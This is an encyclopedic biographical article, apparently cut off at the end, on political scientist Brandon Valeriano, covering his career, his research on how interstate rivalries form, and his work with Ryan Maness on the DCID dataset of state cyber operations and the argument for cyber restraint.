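# Brandon Valeriano: his career from interstate rivalry research to cyber conflict

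## Training and career in outline

Brandon Valeriano is an American political scientist who studies how pairs of states become long-term enemies and how states use computer networks against each other. He trained in the study of war, and much of his first decade of work concerned disputes, alliances and rivalries between states, though most readers will know him from arguments about cyber war. With Ryan Maness, whose doctorate he supervised in Chicago, he manages the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Dispute dataset (DCID), a public record of cyber operations between pairs of states. He has used it to argue that governments use less cyber force against each other than they could. He has given evidence on cyber conflict to legislators in the United States, Britain and Canada.

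### Degrees and posts

Valeriano's *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) dates nearly every post to the month. The table follows it except for the end of the last row.

| Dates | Degree or post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | BA, political science and history | Whittier College |
| 2001 | MA, political science | Vanderbilt University |
| 2003 | PhD, political science | Vanderbilt University |
| Sept 2003 – June 2004 | Visiting senior lecturer | Vanderbilt University |
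| July 2004 – July 2005 | Assistant professor | Texas State University |
| Aug 2005 – July 2012 | Assistant professor | University of Illinois at Chicago |
| Aug 2012 – July 2016 | Lecturer, then (from Aug 2013) senior lecturer | University of Glasgow |
| Aug 2016 – June 2017 | Reader | Cardiff University |
| Dec 2016 – Aug 2021 | Donald Bren Chair of Military Innovation | Marine Corps University |
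| Aug 2019 – Sept 2022 | Senior fellow | Cato Institute |
| Aug 2023 – 2025 or 2026 (apparently) | Assistant professor | Seton Hall University |

In British universities, a lecturer is roughly equivalent to an American assistant professor, and a reader ranks one step below a full professor. Alongside these posts, Valeriano advised the Cyberspace Solarium Commission from 2019 to 2021, which Congress had set up to propose a national cyber strategy.

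Outside records agree with Valeriano's CV where they overlap. Whittier College's *Global Politics Expert and Alumnus Brandon Valeriano '99 Shares Views on Cyber* (2015) gives the same graduation year and double major, and lists him as a senior lecturer at Glasgow in April 2015. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *Brandon Valeriano* page gives the same year for his doctorate.

Valeriano has probably left Seton Hall. According to Seton Hall University's *School of Diplomacy Welcomes New Faculty* (2023), the university hired him to help develop a degree in homeland security and expand its cybersecurity teaching, with classes on AI, drones and space. He looked forward to building something permanent after several years with the military and think tanks. Seton Hall still listed him as an assistant professor in September 2025, but by late November 2026 his name was gone from its *Faculty* page.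 The university had since added new faculty members and two promotions to the page, so his absence isn't due to an outdated list. A missing name is still weaker evidence than an announcement, and it doesn't show exactly when he left or where he went.

### Errors in public biographies

Web biographies of Valeriano contradict each other, mostly because they are out of date. The most common mistake is to say that he still holds the Bren Chair. His CV ends that entry in August 2021 with the note "program ended", so presumably nobody holds the chair now. Lawfare's *Brandon Valeriano* page still lists the chair, the Solarium role and the Cato fellowship as current, and Government Executive's *Author Archive* lists the chair and the fellowship as current. Cato Institute's *Brandon Valeriano* page lists the fellowship as past but the chair as current, although his time in the chair ended a year before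 he left Cato.

Other pages contain errors about the years after Valeriano held the Bren Chair. He spoke at the Swiss Cyber Storm security conference on 25 October 2022, and the conference's *Brandon Valeriano* page lists him as "currently" at Cato, a month after he had left. The Conversation reports that he moved to Seton Hall after the Bren Chair, which is loosely true but omits the two years in between. He spent the first of those years at Cato, and he also remained affiliated with Marine Corps University as a distinguished senior fellow.

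Sources differ on the name of his Donald Bren Chair at Marine Corps University. USENIX's *Brandon Valeriano, Donald Bren Chair of Armed Politics, Marine Corps University* has "Armed Politics" in the heading and "Armed Conflict" in the text, while his CV has "Military Innovation". Several biographies give the title of his 2015 book as *Cyber War versus Cyber Reality* instead of *Cyber War versus Cyber Realities*, and many count one edited volume among his "six books". Seton Hall's announcement listed him under the heading "Professor", although he was an assistant professor.

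Valeriano seems to have held his Cardiff and Marine Corps posts at the same time for about seven months. The Marine Corps post starts in December 2016 and the Cardiff post runs to June 2017. The overlap is probably not an error, because he lists a Cardiff course for the spring of 2017 and an elective at Marine Corps University in the same year.

### Doctoral training at Vanderbilt

Valeriano held a full graduate fellowship at Vanderbilt from 1999 to 2003. Between 2000 and 2002 he also worked as a research assistant under the political scientist James Lee Ray, on a National Science Foundation grant for the Correlates of War, a long-running academic project whose datasets on wars, disputes and alliances underlie much quantitative research on war. The grant supported version 3.0 of the project's dispute data, which moved the end of the record from 1992 to 2001.

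The project defines a militarized interstate dispute as a recorded case in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. Examples include threatening to bomb a neighbour, sending a fleet to a rival's coast and shelling a border post. The project classifies a dispute as a war once it reaches about a thousand battle deaths. Someone has to read the reports of each incident, decide whether it meets the definition, and record who did what to whom and how far it went.

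Researchers then usually arrange the cases by dyad, or pair of states. A war needs two sides, and no one can predict whom a country will fight from facts about that country alone, such as its wealth or type of government. With 190 states in the world, there are 190 × 189 ÷ 2 = 17,955 dyads. The great majority never come near a fight, so it is useful to ask what sets apart the few that do.

A second researcher might not get the same answer from data of this sort. Ray and Valeriano addressed this problem in "Barriers to Replication in Systematic Empirical Research on World Politics", which they presented at a conference in March 2002 and published in the journal *International Studies Perspectives* in 2003. It is the earliest journal article that Valeriano lists. Replicating a study means rerunning its analysis on the same data, by the same steps, to see whether the result is the same. Replication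 can fail without any dishonesty, because an author may not have kept the data file, or may have kept it without the rules that turned the raw cases into variables, or the dataset may have been updated. Replication matters in a field that relies on a few shared datasets, because one coding decision can affect dozens of articles.

The rest of his training covered both statistics and case studies. In 2001 he attended a workshop at Indiana University under J. Scott Long on regression for discrete outcomes, which researchers use when the result is a category, such as war or no war. In January 2002 he attended a training institute on qualitative methods at Arizona State University. He used both kinds of method on the same problem. A paper of October 2001 dealt with the timing of the steps by which states become rivals, and one of April 2003 applied "fuzzy sets", a technique that scores how far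 each case belongs to a category and then looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. After his doctorate he stayed another year to teach courses that included a graduate class on the steps to war and a seminar on interstate rivalry.

### Rivalry, power politics and the steps to war

An interstate rivalry is a relationship in which two states treat each other as enemies over a long period and clash repeatedly. Researchers identify rivalries in two main ways. Some count the militarized disputes between two states over a span of years and call the pairs that pass a threshold enduring rivals. Others look for evidence that two governments saw each other as threatening competitors, whether or not they fought, and call those pairs strategic rivals. The two lists overlap but are not identical, and Valeriano compared them in a conference paper in March 2002. The choice of method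 matters because the first defines rivalry partly by past disputes, which makes further disputes between rivals unsurprising.

Power politics means handling a dispute by alliances, military build-ups and threats instead of by bargaining or rules. Valeriano and Konstantinos Travlos later applied both terms to a familiar case in Duck of Minerva's *The US Iraq Conflict* (2013), a blog post on the 2003 invasion. Saddam Hussein was isolated, far weaker than the United States and had a history of lying, and American officials feared that he would try to break out of his corner by allying himself with Al-Qaeda. Travlos and Valeriano thought this outcome largely hypothetical. With so long a rivalry behind them, though, American policymakers saw threats of force and coercive diplomacy as the only way to prevent it. (The post puts the rivalry at almost 20 years, but its own dates, 1991 to 2003, make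 twelve.)

The steps-to-war theory, which the political scientist John Vasquez had set out by 1993 and later tested with Paul Senese, joins these ideas into a process. Typically, two states claim the same territory, and one of them, doubting that it can prevail alone, forms an alliance for protection. The other state sees a coalition forming against it and finds its own ally or starts to arm. The first state takes this as confirmation of its fears and arms too. This is a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself leave the other less safe. Meanwhile, repeated crises strengthen hardliners on both sides until the two states become rivals that treat almost any move by the other as hostile. Eventually another dispute, perhaps no worse than the earlier ones, ends in war.

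The order can vary, and no single step makes war certain. The claim is about accumulation.

The fullest test of the theory came in 2008, when Senese and Vasquez applied it to militarized disputes from 1816 to 2001 in *The Steps to War*. The last nine years of that record come from the extension Valeriano had worked on as a student. Senese and Vasquez examined whether territorial disputes, alliances, rivalry and arms races make a crisis more likely to escalate to war. They analyzed 1816 to 1945, the Cold War and the years after it separately, which was sensible because a pattern from the era of the old great powers might not hold once states had nuclear weapons. They mainly found that war becomes significantly more likely as the factors combine, so a territorial dispute, already risky by itself, is much riskier between rivals that have allies and are in an arms race.

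If that is right, it's a problem for the belief in "peace through strength" held by many in the realist school of international relations, which puts power first. A government that arms itself and makes threats to deter its opponent may be taking the steps that lead to war.

The evidence shows that alliances and arms races are associated with war, but not that they cause it. Governments that already expect a war look for allies and buy weapons, so an arms race may be more a symptom of coming war than a cause. Senese and Vasquez explain the pattern by perceived threat and the security dilemma, which is plausible, but researchers can't assign alliances at random to test it. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had a rivalry, alliances and an arms race, yet never fought each other directly. They also had no serious dispute over each other's territory, which is where the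 theory expects conflict to begin. The case therefore doesn't refute the theory, though it suggests that the other steps can accumulate for decades without a war. In a review that the publisher chose to quote on the book's page, Alex Bellamy found that the book confirms "many" of the theory's postulates.

Rivalry is unusual among the four factors. Governments decide to sign alliances or build up their armies, but rivalry is a condition that two states end up in, so its origins need explaining. Hensel had noted in his 1996 University of Illinois doctoral dissertation, *The Evolution of Interstate Rivalry*, that past research suggested most interstate conflict takes place between long-time rivals, and that crises within enduring rivalries tend to escalate more than others. Yet researchers had concentrated on existing rivalries and knew little about how adversaries become rivals.

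Valeriano was working on this question by February 2001, when he presented a paper in Chicago called "Steps to Rivalry: Power Politics and Rivalry Initiation". He completed his dissertation, "The Steps to Rivalry: Power Politics and Rivalry Formation", in August 2003. Vasquez had counted rivalry among the things that lead to war, and Valeriano examined an earlier stage, asking whether power politics produces rivals in the first place. He published his answer, the steps-to-rivalry model, ten years later in the book *Becoming Rivals* (Valeriano, 2013).

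## Becoming Rivals and the early work on the causes of war

When Valeriano wrote *Becoming Rivals*, researchers already had good lists of rival states. In *Strategic Rivalries in World Politics*, for example, Michael Colaresi, Karen Rasler and William Thompson had examined 173 strategic rivalries of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and separated those over territory from those over status and influence. Valeriano wanted to explain why these pairs of states had become enemies when thousands of others had not, and to predict such rivalries.

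Rivals fight a large share of all wars. In their Duck of Minerva post on Iraq, Travlos and Valeriano put the share at 69% of wars since 1816. Other counts are closer to half, and the figure depends on the list of rivals used. Even half would be remarkable, because so few pairs of states are rivals. A world of 190 states has 17,955 pairs, and the 173 strategic rivalries would have made up less than 1% of them even if all had been active at once.

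*Becoming Rivals* has a 2013 copyright, and Valeriano's CV gives the same year, but the hardback came out on 18 December 2012. An e-book followed in March 2013 and a paperback in March 2015. Valeriano also published a chapter with almost the same title in 2012, in the second edition of *What Do We Know about War?*, which Vasquez edited, so "Valeriano 2012" could refer to either work. Valeriano's CV lists Routledge as the publisher of the Vasquez volume. This seems to be a mistake, because the library record for the next chapter, Diehl and Goertz's *The rivalry process* (2012), lists Rowman & Littlefield.

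### From a disputed issue to a rivalry

In the steps-to-rivalry model, rivalry is the outcome, and alliances and military build-ups help to produce it.

The process starts with an issue that two governments both care about, and the most dangerous is territory. Many neighbours have such disagreements without becoming rivals, so the issue alone can't explain rivalry. The governments could bargain, go to court or let the matter rest. But one of them may choose power politics instead, and find an ally or build up its forces in the hope that the other will back down.

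The other government, caught in the same security dilemma that drives the steps to war, responds with threats of its own. Neither side has an advantage, the issue is still unresolved, and each resents the other's threats. When the issue comes up again, both are more hostile than before and can cite the last dispute as a reason for distrust. After several rounds, the original issue may hardly matter. In a blog post, *The Birth of a Sports Rivalry* (2013), Valeriano drew on the political scientist David Dreyer to describe how some rivals are so hostile that they will accept harm to themselves as long as the enemy suffers more.

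If the model is right, governments create rivalries largely through their own policies and could often avoid them. The model also implies that a threat can work in one dispute and still be a mistake, because it brings the next dispute closer. Travlos and Valeriano concluded that the way to peace is to settle long rivalries and the issues that keep them going.

### The Iraq chapter

The book's sixth chapter is about Iraq and the United States, and Valeriano's blog post with Travlos builds on it. Their dispute was over Kuwait. Iraq came out of its war with Iran in dire economic trouble, owed Kuwait money and claimed Kuwaiti territory, and in 1990 it tried to solve these problems by force. The post gives the debt to Kuwait as $100 billion, but the usual figure is about $14 billion. The United States took over Britain's old role as the guarantor of Kuwaiti independence and drove the Iraqi army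 out in 1991. This also drew it into Iraq's rivalry with Saudi Arabia.

After the war, the United States and its partners used sanctions and no-fly zones to limit Iraq's military power. Saddam Hussein depended on the army to stay in office, so these measures threatened his rule and perhaps his life. He responded with defiance and lied about his weapons, partly to avoid dishonour. His lies persuaded Western leaders that he was unreliable, and they pressed harder for disarmament. The Cold War was over and the United States could use force easily, which, in Travlos and Valeriano's account, left Saddam no way to give in without losing face.

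Alliances added to the danger. The United States could draw on NATO and Arab partners, while Iraq had never replaced its Cold War link with the Soviet Union. American allies and old enemies surrounded Iraq. It massed troops against Kuwait in 1994 and, according to the post, against Saudi Arabia in 2001, so its neighbours had reasons of their own to fear it. Each threat strengthened the hardliners in both governments and made a negotiated settlement less likely.

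This explains well why weapons inspections, border threats and terrorism alarmed American officials more in Iraq's case than they might have elsewhere, but it is a weaker example of how rivalries begin. In the model, rivalry follows repeated disputes and power politics. Yet Iraq and the United States had been on fairly good terms for much of the 1980s, when Washington helped Iraq against Iran, and they were at war within six months of the invasion of Kuwait. Most of the steps in the post came after that war, so they show more about how the rivalry intensified and led to a second war than about how it started.

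Travlos and Valeriano also had to explain why the United States invaded Iraq and not Iran or North Korea. They answered that neither country had a comparable rivalry with the United States at the time. That is hard to accept, because the United States had fought North Korea from 1950 to 1953 and had had no diplomatic relations with Iran since 1980. If all three countries were rivals of the United States, rivalry alone can't explain the choice.

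One reader of the post objected that neoconservatives had long wanted a pretext to invade Iraq, and that officials such as Paul Wolfowitz turned to Iraq right after the 11 September 2001 attacks without evidence that it was involved. Valeriano replied that the neoconservatives had looked to Iraq in the first place because of the rivalry. He may be right, but the reply makes his explanation hard to disprove, because one could redescribe almost any other cause of the war as an effect of the rivalry.

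Later scholarship has mostly explained the invasion of Iraq in other ways. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides this scholarship into a "security school" and a "hegemony school". The security school holds that the Bush administration mainly wanted to protect the United States from Iraqi weapons and their possible transfer to terrorists, while the hegemony school holds that it wanted to preserve American dominance and spread liberal democracy. Neither school treats rivalry as the main cause, but rivalry is compatible with both explanations, since years of hostility could have made the threat seem more credible or made Iraq the obvious place to assert American power.

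### Earlier accounts of how rivalries begin

Jack Levy, a political scientist at Rutgers University, wrote in an endorsement for Valeriano's publisher that researchers had known little about how rivalries begin "until now". The praise was generous, because others had already worked on the problem.

In his 1996 dissertation, Hensel had treated rivalry as a relationship that changes with each confrontation. He argued that researchers treated it as a fixed label, attached to two states after the fact. He tested his approach with logistic regression (for yes-or-no outcomes), event history analysis (for how long it takes an event to happen) and several case studies. The outcome of a dispute, the issue at stake, the relative strength of the two states and whether they were democracies all affected the chance of another dispute. But as two adversaries built up a longer history of conflict, their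 relationship became what Hensel described as "locked in", with these factors less likely to end the rivalry and later confrontations tending to escalate more.

Hensel attributes growing hostility between states largely to their past conflicts, whereas Valeriano puts more weight on alliances and arming. The two ideas are compatible, but if two states clashed repeatedly without finding allies or building up their forces, Hensel would expect them to become more hostile, while Valeriano's model would give less reason to expect this.

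In *The Path(s) to Rivalry*, Diehl and Stinnett (2001) compared a behavioural approach, in which the way two states act in their early confrontations determines the direction of what follows, with a structural approach, in which rivalry comes from conditions largely outside the two states' immediate control. A combination of the two best explained how rivalries develop. Longer rivalries, however, didn't seem to have any single cause and might come from many small factors together. Valeriano's model is mainly behavioural, so the result supports part of it. But he meant the model to cover all interstate rivalries, and the findings give reason to doubt that one sequence fits every case.

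Rivalries may also begin suddenly. In *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, Diehl and Goertz adapted "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology, where it means long periods of stability separated by short bursts of change. If they are right, two states may become rivals quickly after some shock and then stay rivals for a long time. The start of the American rivalry with Iraq seems to fit this pattern better than one of gradual escalation.

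Ten months after the hardback appeared, Valeriano wrote in *The Birth of a Sports Rivalry* that "we know very little about how rivalries are born in the first place". He suggested that equal power, new issues or changes in the information available to the two sides might start them, and didn't mention alliances or military build-ups. This was a light post about football and teaching, so it is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, but it fits badly with Levy's "until now".

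Vasquez also endorsed Valeriano's book, praising its originality and new data. He was hardly neutral, since he had devised the theory it builds on and had written articles with Valeriano. Neither he nor Levy mentioned a particular result. Valeriano's CV lists reviews of his 2015 and 2018 books on cyber conflict but none of *Becoming Rivals*.

### Whether alliances and arming come first

The main objection to the model, which critics also make to the steps-to-war theory, is that alliances and military build-ups may result from an expected conflict rather than cause it. Researchers would then find more alliances and build-ups among rivals even if these had done nothing to create the rivalry.

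In *Becoming Rivals*, Valeriano combined statistical tests with the Iraq case. He began with the "empirical dynamics" of the steps-to-rivalry model, examined the order of events in the chapter *Timing and the Steps-to-Rivalry Model* (2012), and put the parts together in *The Complete Steps-to-Rivalry Model* (2012). The order matters because an alliance formed after a rivalry has begun can't have caused it.

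It's not obvious when a rivalry begins. A common rule counts two states as enduring rivals if they have at least six militarized disputes over at least 20 years. Suppose a pair has disputes in 1950, 1953, 1958, 1962, 1966 and 1970, and one state gains an ally in 1955. The alliance came five years too late to cause the rivalry if it began with the first dispute, but could have helped cause it if the rivalry began only in 1970, when the pair met the threshold.

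Researchers who identify rivals by their governments' perceptions avoid the threshold but face another difficulty. Rasler and Thompson pointed out that some rivalries and territorial claims emerge at the same time, which leaves no time for alliances and arming to help turn the claim into a rivalry.

Most published tests of timing concern the steps to war, so they bear only indirectly on Valeriano's model. Colaresi and Thompson linked territorial disputes, rivalry, repeated crises, alliances and build-ups in a single model in *Alliances, Arms Buildups and Recurrent Conflict*, and found substantial support for it in data from 1919 to 1995. This makes it less likely that the steps are unrelated risks, but states that expected war might show much the same pattern. Sample (2014), in *From Territorial Claim to War*, addressed that problem directly by examining the order of events in territorial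 claims over the same years. The claims that led to war differed clearly in type from those that didn't, but the steps did not always come in the same order. These results give the causal argument some support, but suggest that no single sequence applies everywhere.

The most recent test gives more support to the idea that the steps to war follow a regular order. *Sequencing the Steps to War* (Atkinson, Owsiak and colleagues, 2024) used path analysis, in which researchers map how conditions may affect one another and estimate the strength of each link, separating direct from indirect effects. With made-up numbers, if contested territory raised rivalry by 0.5 and rivalry raised the risk of war by 0.4, the indirect effect of territory through rivalry would be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, plus any direct effect. The study found a typical sequence and found that territorial disagreements drive the whole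 process, both directly and through the steps they encourage.

This supports the first step in Valeriano's model, the disputed issue. The order of the middle steps is less certain. Atkinson and colleagues list the steps as territory, rivalry, allies and arms race. If states usually follow that order, rivalry helps to produce alliances and arming, not the other way round. Both could be true if early alliances create a rivalry and later ones intensify it. Path analysis alone can't settle the question, because researchers choose the direction of causation before they estimate the effects.

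Testing whether the alliance or the rivalry came first can't fully answer the objection, because governments look ahead. A government that expects a neighbour to become an enemy in five years may sign an alliance now, which would then precede the rivalry without causing it. Alliances also don't always make matters worse. Vasquez and Owsiak compared cases that ended in war with cases that didn't, and found that allies sometimes hold a state back. An ally that refuses to support a reckless policy may prevent the next dispute, so a good model of rivalry would have to distinguish between alliances as well as count them.

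### Articles on war, 2009 and 2010

While turning his dissertation into a book, Valeriano published several articles on the causes of war. In *The Tragedy of Offensive Realism* (2009), he tested the theory that states always seek more power because they want to dominate the international system and survive in it. Two competing theories, one about norms and one about the issues in dispute, described the behaviour of major powers better. The result fits his account of rivalry, which requires that governments can choose whether to use power politics. If they pursued power at every opportunity, the way they handled a particular dispute would hardly need explaining.

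He and Vasquez then took up the more basic problem that different wars may have different causes. In *Classification of Interstate Wars*, Vasquez and Valeriano (2010) sorted every interstate war from 1816 to 1997 by its size, the issues behind it and the behaviour of the states beforehand. They showed that wars can be divided into types so that each war belongs to exactly one. In a companion article, *Identifying and Classifying Complex Interstate Wars*, Valeriano and Vasquez (2010) treated wars with more than two parties as a separate class, which they called "complex" because of the processes that cause them. This matters for research on dyads, or pairs of states, because a war with many parties includes pairs that had little quarrel with each other. Britain and Austria-Hungary, for example, went to war in August 1914 mainly because of other states' disputes.

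In *Pathways to Interstate War*, Valeriano and Victor Marin (2010) also looked for alternative routes to war, using qualitative comparative analysis, the family of methods that includes the fuzzy sets of Valeriano's 2003 paper. They had to classify national leaders as hardliners or not, which nobody had yet done on the theory's terms. They concluded that territorial issues, rivalry, hardliners in power and alliances are all sufficient conditions for war. Arms races, which they had counted among the important steps, are missing from that list. The listed conditions are not all sufficient alone, as the Cold War shows, so the finding makes sense only if they lead to war in combination.

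## From rivalry to cyber conflict in Chicago, Glasgow and Cardiff

Valeriano turned to cyber conflict while teaching in Chicago, two years before he left for Glasgow. In September 2010 he attended a three-day workshop called "From Cybersecurity to Cyberwar" in Newport, Rhode Island, the home of the Naval War College. The following March he and Ryan Maness, then his graduate student, presented a paper called "Persistent Enemies and Cyberwar" at a conference in San Antonio. They reworked it as a chapter for a 2012 book edited by Derek Reveron of the Naval War College.

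In the summer of 2010, security firms found Stuxnet, a computer worm that had wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, and in 2011 the US government declared that it might answer a cyber attack with military force. Valeriano and Maness began with two case studies, one on Russia and Georgia and the other on Iran and the United States. They then started counting cyber incidents because the case studies had raised more questions than they answered, as they recalled in their reply to Choucri, Burton and colleagues (2016) in *Roundtable, Volume XI, No. 7*, a set of reviews on the scholarly network H-Diplo.

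Rivals were a natural place to look because, if governments use cyber weapons at all, those with a long history of hostility should be using them. In a post on Duck of Minerva, Maness and Valeriano start from the expectation that a state will do all it can to harm its rival. If even rivals hold back, other states probably do too. Studying rivals also made the work manageable, since two people could hardly search the news for every pair of states in the world but could do it for 126 pairs of active rivals.

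Later research has cast some doubt on this reasoning. According to the doctoral thesis *Three Essays on International Cyber Threats*, rivals may avoid serious cyber activity because they fear escalation, for example from a cyber operation to a military strike. In *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data*, Valeriano and Maness (2018) also cite a study by Pytlak and Mitchell, which found that the best predictor of which rivals would clash online was the presence of nuclear weapons, while the intensity of the rivalry didn't predict it. If the most hostile states are also the most careful, their restraint is weaker evidence of how other states will behave.

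### How DCID works

In DCID, an incident is a single cyber operation by one state against another with a particular aim, such as stealing a set of files. It may last for hours or weeks and involve millions of intrusions, but it still counts as one incident. A dispute is a campaign of one or more incidents.

The dataset includes an incident only if the two states involved appear on a standard list of enduring or strategic rivals. A government must have carried out or approved the operation. The target must be a government body or something important to the country, such as a power grid, a defence contractor or a major news organisation. At least two verifiable sources, usually government statements or reports by security firms, must attribute the incident to a state. Attribution often takes months, so the coders wait at least a calendar year before coding an incident.

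They then record the method, the target, the kind of damage and the aim. In the version that Valeriano and Maness described in 2018, the aim falls into one of four classes:

- **Disruption** is cheap and brief, such as defacing a website or flooding it with traffic until it stops working.
- **Short-term espionage** steals something for immediate use, as when Russia took and leaked the Democratic Party's emails in 2016.
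- **Long-term espionage** builds an advantage over years, as when China stole plans for the F-35 fighter.
- **Degradation** tries to damage the target's equipment or capabilities.

Coders also score severity. The scale in version 2.0 runs from one, for probing a network, to ten, for mass death directly caused by the operation. The team announced that version in October 2022 in the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, which reports 115 incidents at level four, a few at five or six and none higher.

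The Stuxnet worm counts as one incident between the United States and Iran. It belongs to the Olympic Games dispute, which also includes the spying programs Duqu and Flame. Its target was a non-military government site, and its aim was degradation. No incident in version 2.0 scores above six for severity, so Stuxnet scores six at most.

Some of the coding is harder. Neither the United States nor Israel, its reported partner, has officially admitted to Stuxnet, and the fullest press account of their responsibility came in June 2012, two years after the worm's discovery, so even a year's wait can be too short. Since 2017 the coders have also had to decide whether the target made a concession. Iran went on enriching uranium after Stuxnet, but in 2015 it accepted limits on its programme after years of sanctions. Crediting the worm with that agreement would be a stretch, but coders still have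 to decide which concessions to attribute to an operation.

To check such judgements, Valeriano and Maness hired three other coders for each round and had 15 military officers review the more subjective entries in version 1.1.

| Version | Released | Years covered | Incidents | Espionage | Disruption | Degradation | Concessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2012 | 2001–2011 | 110 | – | – | – | – |
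| 1.1 | 2017 | 2000–2014 | 192 | 51% | 36% | 13% | about 5% |
| 1.5 | 2019 | 2000–2016 | 266 or 272 | 54% | 33% | 13% | 4.5% |
| 2.0 | 2022 | 2000–2020 | 433 | 61% | 28% | 10.7% | 2.8% |

Valeriano and Jensen (2019), in *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, give 272 incidents for version 1.5, and the shares in the table come from their figures. The announcement of version 2.0 gives 266 for version 1.5. The difference is too small to affect any argument, but it's awkward for a project whose researchers ask others to replicate its results.

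### The first results

Valeriano and Maness submitted their first article on the data, *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict Between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11*, in early 2012, and it came out in 2014, when Valeriano was in Glasgow. They counted 110 incidents in 45 disputes, an average of ten incidents a year among the states with the most reason to attack each other. Most of the incidents did little damage, and only 20 of the 126 rival pairs, about 16%, had any cyber conflict.

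Most of the disputes were also regional, although a hacker can reach a distant country as easily as a neighbour. Valeriano and Maness had expected this, because rivals tend to be neighbours who disagree about territory. On this view, cyber conflict is mainly another way for states to pursue existing rivalries.

Valeriano and Maness developed the argument in *Cyber War versus Cyber Realities* (2015), which uses almost the same data, with 111 incidents. They argue that there is very little evidence that cyber war is a serious threat or is likely to become one. Their explanation is cyber restraint, the claim that states use less cyber force against each other than they could. They argue that states hold back because an enemy can copy a cyber weapon and use it against its makers. The weapon also usually works only once, because the victim then repairs the flaw that let it in. Damage may spread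 to civilians or draw other countries into the conflict, and the victim may retaliate with bombs.

The book examines three cases in detail: Stuxnet, the attacks on Estonian websites in 2007 and the Shamoon virus of 2012. The Estonian attacks came from Russia after Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial. Russia could have taken harsher measures, such as cutting off energy, but didn't, and NATO officials tried to calm the dispute. Shamoon, probably Iranian, wiped some 30,000 hard drives at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and the Saudi government barely responded. Valeriano and Maness also found that rivals usually cooperate about as much after a cyber attack as they did before.

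One weakness is that the reasons for restraint don't form a single theory. Jon Lindsay of the University of Toronto, reviewing the book with Choucri and colleagues, pointed out that Valeriano and Maness reject deterrence as an explanation but also say states fear military retaliation, which is what deterrence means. Valeriano and Maness replied that restraint comes from fear of the unknown and deterrence from fear of the known. This doesn't quite answer Lindsay, since the United States and NATO had said openly that they might respond to a cyber attack with force. Valeriano and Maness did agree that researchers needed to do more work on what holds states back.

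### What public data miss

The most obvious objection to the data is that states try to keep their cyber operations secret. Washington Monthly's *What's the Real Cybersecurity Risk* (2013) raised it about a working paper covering 106 incidents, a year before the journal article came out. The data came from media reports, and the operations that reach the media may differ from those that don't.

Paul Diehl, whose work on rivalry Valeriano had built on, pressed the point in his review. One study had found 160 successful cyber attacks a week on American companies alone, and Diehl doubted that rival states had carried out little more than a hundred in a decade. He thought that news sources would favour Western victims and successful attacks. Lindsay added that the best espionage goes undetected, and that the public would know far less about American hacking if Edward Snowden hadn't leaked National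 Security Agency documents in 2013.

In their reply, Valeriano and Maness said that the company figures included a lot of noise, and that they counted only operations by states that wanted to affect foreign policy. They knew of no significant incident they had missed. Snowden's documents had added a few cases to their newer data, but these showed more of the same competition between the United States and China. In 2018 they went further and argued that hidden incidents eventually become known, which leaves researchers with a representative sample.

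That last claim is hard to accept, because nobody can compare the known operations with the unknown ones. Secrecy makes any count of espionage doubtful, but it matters less for the claim that states rarely cause great destruction. A city without power is difficult to hide, though the cause may stay uncertain.

The possible omission of failed attacks is a more serious gap. Valeriano and Maness argued that an attack nobody notices has no effect to measure. That is reasonable when studying what cyber operations achieve, but it works poorly for studying restraint. A government that tries and fails to black out its rival's capital has not shown restraint, yet the attempt may never appear in DCID.

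Attribution is another problem. Valeriano and Maness criticized a rival list, the Council on Foreign Relations' cyber operations tracker, for including incidents in which a state was only a suspect. They found that in 74% of its entries, the field for the responsible group was blank or contained a phrase such as "believed to be". They took this as uncertainty about whether a state was responsible, which probably overstates the problem, because one can know that China was behind an operation without knowing which group carried it out. Their own rule of two sources is stricter, but two reports may rely on the same security firm's analysis, and such firms publish reports partly to advertise their skills.

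Version 2.0 added a technical report to each entry. US Army Cyber Command and other government bodies helped with the work. According to the Modern War Institute announcement, this creates a bias that the team can reduce but not eliminate, but the new version also contains more American operations than other collections. That at least suggests that the government help didn't keep American operations out.

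Researchers still disagree about how to measure the severity of cyber conflict. *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (2026) argues that earlier studies often used the number or severity of incidents as a proxy for escalation, which makes their results hard to compare. A dozen mild incidents in a year may be routine for two rivals or may be the start of a crisis.

### How often cyber operations win concessions

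By the time he moved to Cardiff in 2016, Valeriano was working with Maness and Benjamin Jensen on whether cyber operations succeed. Their book *Cyber Strategy* (2018) uses version 1.1 of the data, which covers 192 incidents: 97 of espionage, 70 of disruption and 25 of degradation. Only about 5%, or roughly ten, led to a change in the target's behaviour. The incidents also tended not to set off escalating retaliation.

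The proportion has since fallen from 4.5% in version 1.5 to 2.8% in version 2.0. The team added more than 160 incidents but apparently found no more concessions, since both percentages work out to about 12.

These percentages are a harsh test of cyber operations, because most aren't meant to win a concession. A spy who copies the plans of a fighter aircraft has succeeded if nobody notices. A fairer test would count only the operations that aimed to change a government's behaviour. If all ten or so concessions in *Cyber Strategy* had followed the 25 degradation operations, the success rate for that group would be about 40%. The real rate is probably much lower, but this upper limit shows how much the result depends on which operations are counted. But a state that hacks its rival often threatens or sanctions it too, so the hacking may have contributed little even to the recorded concessions.

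Valeriano and Maness had already made part of this distinction in their reply on H-Diplo, where they said that attempts at coercion often failed but espionage and disruption did have effects. The low rate of concessions is therefore good evidence against the idea that a government can force its rival to give way with little effort through cyber operations, but it is not evidence that such operations are useless.

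### Restraint or difficulty

Low severity has several possible explanations. States may be able to do great damage but choose not to, as Valeriano and Maness argue. They may also try and fail because the operation is difficult or the defence is good. Diehl suggested that cyber attacks are of little use in the disputes that matter most to rivals. Most of the rival pairs in the data were neighbours with a territorial dispute, and a state cannot seize territory by hacking. Valeriano and Maness said, when asked, that cyber operations do not help in such disputes.

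DCID can't show which of these explanations is right, because it records states' actions but not their capabilities. Diehl also complained that the theory left out defence almost entirely. Valeriano and Maness accepted this and promised a dataset of states' cyber capabilities.

A better test would be a state with strong hackers, much at stake and little reason left to hold back. Russia came close to meeting these conditions when it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022.

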